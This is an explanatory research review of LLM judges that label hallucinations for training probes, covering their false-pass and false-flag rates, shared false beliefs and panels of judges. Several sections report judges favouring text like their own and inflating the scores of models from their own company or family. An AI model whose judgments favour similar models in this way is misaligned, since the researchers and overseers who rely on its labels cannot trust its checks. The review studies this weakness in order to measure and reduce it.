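# Correlated errors between LLM judges and the language models whose hallucinations they label

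## How do language models come to label other models' hallucinations?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are false or made-up statements presented as fact, such as a wrong date of birth or a court case that never took place. Researchers who look for signs of hallucination inside a model, called the studied model, need many of its statements, each labeled as true or hallucinated. They often get the labels from a second language model, called the judge, which may have access to web search.

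Some of a judge's mistakes are errors it shares with the studied model. These are more likely when both models have the same false belief, knowledge gap or source. For example, if the training text of both models repeats a popular myth, the studied model may state the myth and the judge may label it as true.

The usual detector in this research is a probe, which is a small, often linear classifier that predicts the label from the studied model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation.

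### Why machines label long answers

A researcher can compare the answer to a quiz question with a reference answer, but no reference answer exists for a long answer about a legal case or a scientist's life, which mixes true and false details over many paragraphs. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted an average of 63.6 checkable claims per long answer by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which takes several searches to verify.

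If checking each claim takes five minutes, a person would need more than five hours to check one answer with that many claims. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on about 22,000 long answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) still treats human-verified labels as the gold standard, but notes their cost and that even a vigilant annotator can miss a subtle error in a long text.

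Machine labelling with search is also expensive. Prasad and colleagues wanted to score a model's corrections of its own hallucinations during training. They estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would cost about $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, while their probes did the scoring for about $3,818. This price gap explains why researchers in these studies commonly use a judge model once to produce a set of labels, train a probe to reproduce them, and then run only the probe.

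### From prompt to label

Obeso and colleagues start with prompts that call for detailed answers. The existing LongFact set has 2,280 such prompts. The team added LongFact++, which is about ten times as large and covers narrow topics, biographies, requests for cited literature and landmark US court cases. They kept to famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about lesser-known ones. After each question, they add a standard request for as many names, numbers, places and dates as possible.

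Five models answered: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google, Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-Small-24B from Mistral. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with web search, then acted as judge. It received the question and the whole answer, with instructions to pick out each entity (a person, organisation, place, date, quantity or citation), copy the shortest span of text that contains it, search for evidence and label it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity passes only if it exists and is correct in its sentence, so a real university fails if the person in question never studied there.

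The instructions let the judge use its own knowledge as well as the sources it finds, so a label from this pipeline can be based on Claude's memory, a web page or both. Readers cannot tell which from the label alone.

The researchers then discarded every span that they could not match to the original text, because Claude occasionally returned a span that did not occur in the answer, in effect a hallucination by the judge. They also reduced the three labels to two. "Supported" became y = 0, and both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" became y = 1 (hallucinated), so a true fact that Claude could not verify counts as a hallucination.

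### From label to probe score

The probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations for the token, which Obeso and colleagues took from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training a linear probe adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, so that the scores match the judge's labels as closely as possible.

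A span is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The training objective therefore has two parts. The first compares every token with its label and gives tokens inside entity spans ten times the weight of the surrounding text. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each span, and its share of the objective grows from zero to 100% during training. At test time, an entity's score is also the highest score of any token in it.

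The team also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds small trainable matrices (low-rank adapters) to the studied model's layers. Training can then change the model's activations as well as the probe's weights.

Suppose Llama-3.3-70B writes, in a biography of a minor chemist, that she joined a national academy in 1946, when in fact she was never a member.

1. Claude copies out the span "joined the academy in 1946" and searches for her name together with the academy's.
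2. It finds a membership list without her and answers "Not Supported". The span gets y = 1. Had it found nothing either way, it would have answered "Insufficient Information", with the same result.
3. The probe computes w·h + b for each token. Say the highest value is 1.5, on the year. Since σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, the span's score is 0.82.
4. The score agrees well with the label, and the penalty in training is small: −ln(0.82), or about 0.20.

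Suppose instead that Claude finds an unreliable web page that repeats the claim, or treats the claim as known, so the label becomes y = 0. The same score of 0.82 now brings a penalty of −ln(0.18), about 1.7, and training pushes the probe to give a false statement a lower score.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, used a similar method but labelled whole claims instead of entities. In their example, a model writes that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The label is "false", and the probe gives the claim a 0.48 probability of being true. The training labels came from an automatic verifier that searches Wikipedia or the web. They "treat [it] as an oracle", meaning they assume it is always right. Few studies in this field state that assumption so openly,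 but any study that uses a judge's labels without correction depends on it.

### What the headline scores measure

The standard measure for such detectors is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated entity a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On answers by Llama-3.3-70B to LongFact prompts, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for the LoRA probe, 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy needs no training labels. The model continues the text ten times from just before the entity, and the method measures how far the continuations differ in meaning. When each detector wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the hallucinated ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

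Claude assigned the labels "hallucinated" and "supported" in these figures, because the same pipeline labelled both the training data and the long-answer test sets. The figure of 0.90 is therefore the probability that the LoRA probe ranks an entity Claude rejected above one Claude accepted. It measures agreement with Claude, and how closely it also measures agreement with the facts depends on how often, and on which entities, Claude is wrong.

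### The judge's two error rates

A judge that labels each claim as true or hallucinated can err by rejecting a true claim (a false flag) or accepting a hallucinated one (a false pass). The false-flag rate α is the share of true claims that the judge rejects, and the false-pass rate β is the share of hallucinated claims that it accepts.

| | Judge labels it supported | Judge labels it hallucinated |
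|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | correct (1 − α) | false flag (α) |
| **Claim is hallucinated** | false pass (β) | correct (1 − β) |

Each row adds up to 1, so the share of wrong labels in a dataset also depends on how common hallucinations are. If 200 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated and a judge has α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, the judge produces 80 false flags and 40 false passes. It labels 240 claims as hallucinated, a third of which are true, and 760 as supported, about 5% of which are false. These numbers are made up, but Obeso and colleagues found errors of both kinds when they checked their own labels.

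Both rates are also averages. A β of 0.20 could come from a judge that misses a random fifth of hallucinations, or from one that misses none in most subjects and nearly all in a few. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes the noise in training labels as systematic and dependent on the sample. This is claim-dependent noise, where the probability of a wrong label varies from claim to claim. Shared errors are one form of it, and the two averages cannot show whether they are present.

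### One set of labels, several papers

Obeso and colleagues published their labelled answers because labelling was expensive and because one model's labelled answers could be used to train a probe on another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUCs differing by no more than 0.02.

Liang and Wang (2025) reused the released labels in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* to train linear probes and small neural-network probes on Qwen2.5-7B. They call the labels high-quality and report no new check of them. Their AUC on LongFact is 0.95 for the neural-network probe and 0.90 for the linear one. These values are not comparable with the earlier ones because Liang and Wang score tokens, while the earlier study scores entities. The values also warrant caution because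 the results table gives identical figures for AUC and accuracy in every row that has both, which is unlikely for two different measures.

Reusing labels saves money and makes methods easier to compare. But if Claude accepted a false claim, that claim stays labeled "true" for everyone who downloads the data. If two papers find that probes work well on these labels, the second is not independent evidence that the labels are right.

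### Judges in the pipelines of 2026

Several later studies kept the design and changed the judge. Prasad and colleagues reused the LongFact++ prompts but replaced Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracts the claims from Gemma-3-12B's answers and grades them with web search. Their probe reaches an AUC of 0.94 against those grades. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google. The study also retrains Gemma, using rewards from similar probes trained on Gemini's verdicts about Gemma's corrections, so Gemini's mistakes can influence what the retrained model writes.

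Claude remained a common choice. In *HART*, a further study, Liang and Wang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search to mark hallucinated passages, and people then refined the annotations. Batches in which the human and machine labels differed too often went back for relabelling. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) relies on Claude 4.5 to label about 200,000 single steps in the written reasoning of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, too many for people to label in full.

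Judges' access to evidence varies considerably. For two of its sets of short questions, *NeuroActiSep* (2026) first checks each answer against a list of accepted answers by text matching. It sends only the unmatched answers to a judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Having the accepted answers makes the labels depend less on what the judge knows.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label answers to LongFact, which has no reference answers. GPT-5 mini was a closed-book judge, labelling each long answer as a whole without any search. When it labelled an answer hallucinated, the researchers ran the check again and dropped the answer if the second verdict was favourable. This removes some false flags but doesn't catch hallucinations that the judge accepted, because only flagged answers were rechecked. If the judge and the studied model had both learned the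 same false claim, the judge would accept it. Fujikawa and Sato suggest evaluation with independent human labels.

*LEMON* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B to label the answers of two smaller models from the same family, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judge looks for passages that a given document contradicts or does not support, so gaps in world knowledge matter less than they do on LongFact. But the judge can still misread the document in the same way as the smaller models, and the labels include no second opinion from outside the family that could reveal these shared errors.

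## When is a judge's mistake correlated with the model's mistake?

A judge may repeat some of the studied model's mistakes and avoid others, whether it comes from the same model family or another company. To measure how correlated their errors are, a researcher needs to know which of the model's hallucinated claims the judge would also have generated.

### The excess false-pass rate

For each claim by the studied model, let Y = 1 if the claim is hallucinated and Y = 0 if it is true. The judge's label J is coded the same way, so a false pass is a hallucinated claim that the judge labels true (Y = 1 and J = 0).

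Suppose a researcher also puts the underlying question to the judge closed-book, without showing it the studied model's answer. Let B = 1 if the judge would assert the same false claim, and B = 0 if it would give a different answer or none. The excess false-pass rate is

Δ = P(J = 0 | Y = 1, B = 1) − P(J = 0 | Y = 1, B = 0).

This is the judge's false-pass rate on hallucinations it would assert closed-book, minus its false-pass rate on those it would not.

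Take two judges that label the same 300 hallucinated claims. Each judge believes 60 of them and passes 60. The numbers are made up.

| | Passes among the 60 it believes | Passes among the other 240 | Passes among all 300 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | 12 (20%) | 48 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 0 |
| **Second judge** | 40 (67%) | 20 (8%) | 60 (20%) | 0.58 |

Both judges have a false-pass rate β of 0.20, but only the second tends to pass what it believes. The two quantities are connected:

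β = P(J = 0 | Y = 1, B = 0) + Δ × P(B = 1 | Y = 1).

For the second judge, this gives 0.083 + 0.583 × 0.20 = 0.20. If the same judge labelled another model and believed half of that model's hallucinations, β would rise to about 0.38, assuming the pass rates within the two groups stayed the same. So a false-pass rate measured on one studied model may not hold for another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking error rates against true answers for each pair of model and judge.

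Their own experiment is an extreme case. The judge answered multiple-choice questions itself, and another model's answer counted as correct if it matched the judge's. The judge therefore passed every wrong answer it shared with the model and no other wrong answers, so Δ = 1. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models.

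Δ covers only hallucinated claims because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) defines two tests as conditionally dependent if their results are correlated even among people with the same true disease status.

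### Four reasons for failing together

The judge and the studied model may share a false belief, such as the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school. The judge may then accept the myth as true when the model states it, but it may also label a correct statement that he did well as a hallucination. Only the first error repeats the model's mistake.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly judges rely on their own beliefs. The researchers gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade against it, sometimes replacing the reference with a wrong answer that contradicted the judge's closed-book answer. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially sharply on answers that matched the false reference, because the judges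 often rejected them. When the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the reference, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judges could follow the instructions but gave their own beliefs priority.

The experiment makes a positive Δ more plausible, even for a judge that has been given evidence, but it does not measure Δ because the researchers supplied the false claims. The effect varies greatly between models. GPT-5's accuracy in the same test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

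A judge's mistake can be correlated with the model's when both lack the same information. Suppose the studied model makes up a median efficiency of 17.3% for some type of solar cell. A judge that also lacks the correct figure cannot tell that this one is made up, and may accept it because it sounds plausible.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 45,441 device records to compute the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Qwen3-14B answered the questions in six set-ups, five with retrieval and one closed-book. Of the closed-book answers, 4.2% were correct. When Qwen3-14B graded these answers without seeing the computed answers, it accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones.

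Their totals imply that it accepted only about 40% of the wrong answers from the other five set-ups. A model's tendency to agree with itself cannot fully explain this gap, because the smaller Qwen3-8B, which had written none of the answers, accepted 91.3% of the wrong closed-book answers and about 50% of the other wrong ones. Another cause may be the way a model writes when it has no sources to cite.

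A judge's ignorance can also cause false flags, depending on what the judge does when in doubt. Without the solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of all wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. But it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the set-up that could query the database of device records. In Obeso and colleagues' pipeline, every true claim that the judge cannot verify becomes a false flag.

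Δ largely fails to measure shared ignorance. A judge that has no information about a solar cell is unlikely to produce exactly the same wrong figure as the model, so B is probably 0. If the judge passes the claim anyway, the second term in the formula grows and Δ shrinks. To detect shared ignorance, a researcher would have to compare the judge's pass rates on questions it can and cannot answer closed-book.

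The judge and the studied model can rely on the same wrong source. Suppose a web page says a painter was born in Lyon, but she was actually born in Grenoble. The studied model learned the error from the page during training, and the judge finds the page when it searches. The judge passes the claim although it had no earlier belief about the painter, so again B = 0.

A source that leaves out a true fact can lead a judge to flag a correct answer as a hallucination. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with lists of accepted answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists were incomplete. These results don't measure how often a false web page misleads both the judge and the model it labels.

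**Common difficulty.** Two systems can also fail on the same claim for unrelated reasons. Suppose the studied model writes that a reservoir holds 1.2 million cubic metres, when the true figure is 1.2 billion. The judge finds the right page but overlooks the unit and accepts the claim. Neither model had learned anything false about the reservoir, but large numbers with units are easy to get wrong. If the studied model had given the right figure, the same slip could have made the judge flag a correct claim.

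Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for computer programs that separate teams write for the same task. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two independently chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate of joint failure expected if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so programs written by teams with no contact will still fail together more often than chance. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) explains that when different inputs are difficult for two systems, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance. This covariance can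 be negative if one system does well on the inputs that are hard for the other.

Difficulty alone can produce a positive Δ. Suppose 100 of the 300 hallucinated claims are hard and 200 are easy. The judge believes 40% of the hard claims and 10% of the easy ones. It passes hard and easy claims at these same rates, whether or not it believes them. As before, it believes 60 claims and passes 60.

- Of the 60 claims it believes, 40 are hard and 20 easy. It passes 16 + 2 = 18 of them, or 30%.
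- Of the other 240, 60 are hard and 180 easy. It passes 24 + 18 = 42 of them, or 17.5%.

So Δ is 0.125, even though the judge's beliefs affected none of its verdicts. Δ would be zero if we compared only claims of similar difficulty.

Where researchers have made such an adjustment, difficulty explained little of the correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from several companies choose the better of two answers. Adjusting for difficulty changed the average correlation between two judges' errors from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often weaker judges failed, which may miss what is hard for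 strong ones. Choosing the better answer is also a different task from checking facts.

### Label errors of other kinds

Judges' errors are more stable than random errors. If a judge flipped one label in ten by chance, a second run would flip different ones, and a majority vote over many runs would remove most of the errors. But when Han, Zhou and Yuan had Claude regrade 300 answers without the solutions, 97.3% of the verdicts stayed the same, although only 84.9% of its verdicts in the main test were correct.

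Error rates can also differ between true and hallucinated claims. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls such noise instance-independent if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. Every true claim then has the same false-flag rate α and every hallucinated claim has the same false-pass rate β, so Δ = 0.

With claim-dependent noise, the two rates become functions α(x) and β(x) of the claim x. Methods for learning from such labels often need a limit on the noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) assumes that α(x) + β(x) is below 1 for every x, so that the label is informative about every kind of example. A false belief can violate this condition. For example, a judge that believes the myth about Einstein's school marks passes the false version and flags the true one. Both rates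 are then close to 1 on that subject, so the judge's labels there are worse than coin flips, however good they are on average. Tests that ignore where the errors fall are therefore too optimistic, as *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues.

A judge's errors can depend on the claim without being correlated with the errors of the model it labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether short answers contained particular points from a checklist. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so there was no model under study whose false beliefs the judge could have shared.

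A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer their own writing, and later work that links this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. The preference should make a judge more likely to accept both true and false claims, raising β and lowering α. Rewriting a claim in another style should reduce the preference but would not change a false belief that the judge and the model share. Style cannot explain the inflated scores that Kim and colleagues found for models from the judge's own company, because their judges only compared multiple-choice answers.

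Finally, the judge may use another definition of hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human labels on 900 answers to short questions. When told to reject anything that the reference answer did not support, GPT-5.4 made 381 false flags and only 4 false passes. It often flagged an answer wrongly because the answer added a true detail that the short reference lacked. A prompt that asked for factual correctness cut false flags to 76 but raised false passes to 47. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem of judges that put their own beliefs first.

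### Why accuracy and kappa miss shared errors

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its labels with human ones. They report accuracy or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose the two judges from the first example also label 700 true claims, and each flags 70 of them. Each judge then labels 240 + 630 = 870 of the 1,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 87%. For both, p_e is 0.576 and κ is 0.69. Accuracy and κ depend only on how many claims fall into each of the four combinations of truth and label, and these four counts are the same for both judges. A researcher has to split the hallucinated claims by B to tell the judges apart.

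A judge can agree with humans almost every time and still share the model's mistakes. *HALP* (2026), a study of probes on models that process images and text, used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 97% of 200 examples, and the study concludes that the judge is suitable for large-scale labelling. But agreement would be 97% whether the six or so disagreements were unrelated errors or were all hallucinations that GPT-4 accepted because it shared the model's mistake.

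The overall hallucination rate is even less informative, because false passes and false flags can cancel out. When Han, Zhou and Yuan showed Claude the database queries and their results, it judged 52.2% of the answers from that set-up correct, close to the true figure of 52.6%. But it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones.

Some statistics require no human labels, but they cannot isolate the judge's errors. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from error-free verdicts.

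## Do language models hold the same false beliefs?

A language model's false belief here means a false claim that the model asserts when asked closed-book. If the judge holds few of the studied model's false beliefs, shared beliefs can add little to the judge's false-pass rate, even if Δ is large. Researchers have hardly measured this overlap for long answers, but they have often measured it on multiple-choice tests, where two models with the same false belief should choose the same wrong option.

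### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues analysed answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

If a question has k options, two models that pick at random among the k − 1 wrong ones agree with probability 1/(k − 1). This is 1/3 for HELM's questions, which have four options, and 1/9 for most of the Hugging Face questions, which have ten.

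| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random picks | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Two models from different companies can give almost all the same wrong answers when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

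A regression then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a company added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the coefficients imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong.

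Many probe studies pair a strong judge with a small model. For a HELM pair with one model a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the same coefficients give about 58%, slightly less than for two average models but still far above chance.

### How shared answers distort a judge's labels

Because the judge's own answers served as the key in the judge experiment by Kim and colleagues, the error in a model's score is

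judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same option) − P(model right, judge wrong).

In this example, a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and grades a weaker and a stronger model. The numbers are made up, except for the 60% rate at which two models agree when both are wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Correct, and the judge is correct too | 560 | 770 |
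| Correct, but the judge is wrong | 40 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 160 | 70 |
| Both wrong with the same option | 96 | 42 |
| Answers the judge marks correct | 656 | 812 |

The weaker model scores 65.6% instead of 60%, and the stronger one scores 81.2% instead of 90%. If agreement were at the chance level of 1/3, the weaker model would score 61.3%, so most of its 5.6-point gain comes from agreement above chance.

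A researcher who needs labels for a probe should look at the two error rates separately. The judge passes 96 of the weaker model's 400 wrong answers (β = 0.24) and 42 of the stronger model's 100 (β = 0.42), even though the stronger model's overall score is too low. A strong model's few mistakes tend to be on questions that the judge also gets wrong.

Real judges do not simply compare an answer with their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* comes closer to practice. It introduces a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

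κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement c_obs uses the probabilities that the two models give to each option. For one question, it is the sum over all options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), which is the chance that both models choose the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is c_obs. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1)),

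where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Suppose both averages are 0.7 and every question has ten options. Then c_exp = 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50. If c_obs is 0.60, κ_p is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

In the experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate CAPA. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84.

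Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate without the options, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

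This is good evidence that a closed-book judge favours models with similar mistakes. It does not prove that the shared mistakes are the cause, since similar models may write in similar ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The judges were open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and the effect was larger for small judges.

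Using better models may not make their errors less correlated. When the researchers grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group, the mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Agreement about things that do not exist

Two models can also agree on a subject that neither has read about. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shared Imagination* with models from 2023 and 2024. One model made up a concept in a college subject such as physics and wrote a four-option question about it, including the "correct" answer. Another model then had to answer the question without seeing the first conversation.

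No knowledge could help with these questions, so chance would be 25%. The 13 models, from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, chose the "correct" answer 54% of the time, excluding questions they refused to answer. Models usually did best on the ones written by themselves or by models in their own family. When the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept, the rate rose to 86%, although the model answering never saw the paragraph.

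The researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. They found some clues to the answers. For example, the correct option was often the longest in questions based on a paragraph. But no simple rule explained the models' success. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B did not show the effect.

These agreements suggest that models tend to rate similar claims as plausible. They are not shared false beliefs, because the models had not been trained on the concepts. This similarity makes it riskier to use a judge that lacks the same knowledge as the studied model, because the judge may rate a made-up claim as plausible for the same reason that the studied model generated it.

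The wording of the judge's task may matter. When asked directly, models often recognised that an invented paragraph did not describe a real concept. They were much less likely to choose "the concept does not exist" when it was the fifth option in a multiple-choice question about that concept.

### A judge from another company

Shared errors don't seem to come mainly from a company's data and training methods, so choosing a judge from another company may not avoid most of them. Hossain and colleagues had recent models pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for such judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation between judges from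 different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Part of the reason is that unequal error rates limit the correlation. If one judge errs on 11% of items and the other on 34%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.49, even if the second judge makes every error the first does, but 0.07 is still far below that limit.

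This is encouraging for probe research, because Obeso and colleagues also studied three of the five small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) with Claude as judge. However, the experiment compared the models' errors as judges of other models' answers, and did not test whether Claude would accept the false claims that these models make themselves.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, examined ten judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. An Ising model is a formula from physics for many two-valued variables that influence one another in pairs. Here the variables are the judges' votes J₁ to J_K, each 0 or 1, on an item whose true label is y:

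P(J₁, …, J_K | Y = y) ∝ exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k).

h_j describes how readily judge j votes 1. The second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The coupling W_jk is zero if the votes of judges j and k have no direct link once the true label and the other votes are known, and positive if the two judges tend to vote 1 together.

The judges decided whether a passage answered a question (relevance), whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives the average couplings.

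| Pairs of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Anthropic | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Both from Meta | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Both from DeepSeek | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| From different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

Coupling is usually stronger between models from the same family, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. But on relevance, models from the same family are barely more coupled than models from different families, and on summaries the two DeepSeek models are less coupled than the average pair from different families. Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless write on their conference poster that coupling is consistently stronger within families.

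The summary task is the most similar to labelling hallucinations, because the wrong summaries contained factual errors. The judges were nearly independent on these summaries, which would mean few shared false passes. However, the errors had been planted, and the judges could compare each summary with the article, so a false belief about the world had little opportunity to mislead several judges at once.

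The method can also count an error as correct when nearly all ten judges make it, because it infers the true labels from their votes, without human labels.

Using a judge from another company is therefore a sensible precaution against errors specific to one model family. But researchers should not assume that its errors are independent of the studied model's, especially if both models are among the strongest available.

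### Panels of judges

A researcher could use several judges and take the majority label, instead of using one judge from another company. If three judges each pass 20% of hallucinated claims and their errors are independent, a majority passes 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of those claims. If all three pass the same claims, a majority still passes 20%.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' majority answer was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly.

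Most of the majority vote's shortfall against its best member must come from models failing on the same questions. If every question were equally hard, 15 independent models with the same average accuracy of about 75% would reach about 98% by majority vote. The weaker models, the lowest of which scored 57.7%, can therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it overstates how often two failing models agree. For example, if three of four failing models choose the same option, the share is 75%, but only three of the six pairs (50%) agree.

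At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the answers but that voting cannot identify them. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this conclusion, because 15 random guessers would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Models in the study also clustered by ability instead of by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since this comparison counts agreement on correct answers, accurate models would appear similar even if they shared no false beliefs.

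Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel is worth with the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With ρ = 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. However many judges with the same average correlation joined the panel, it could not exceed 1/0.391, about 2.6.

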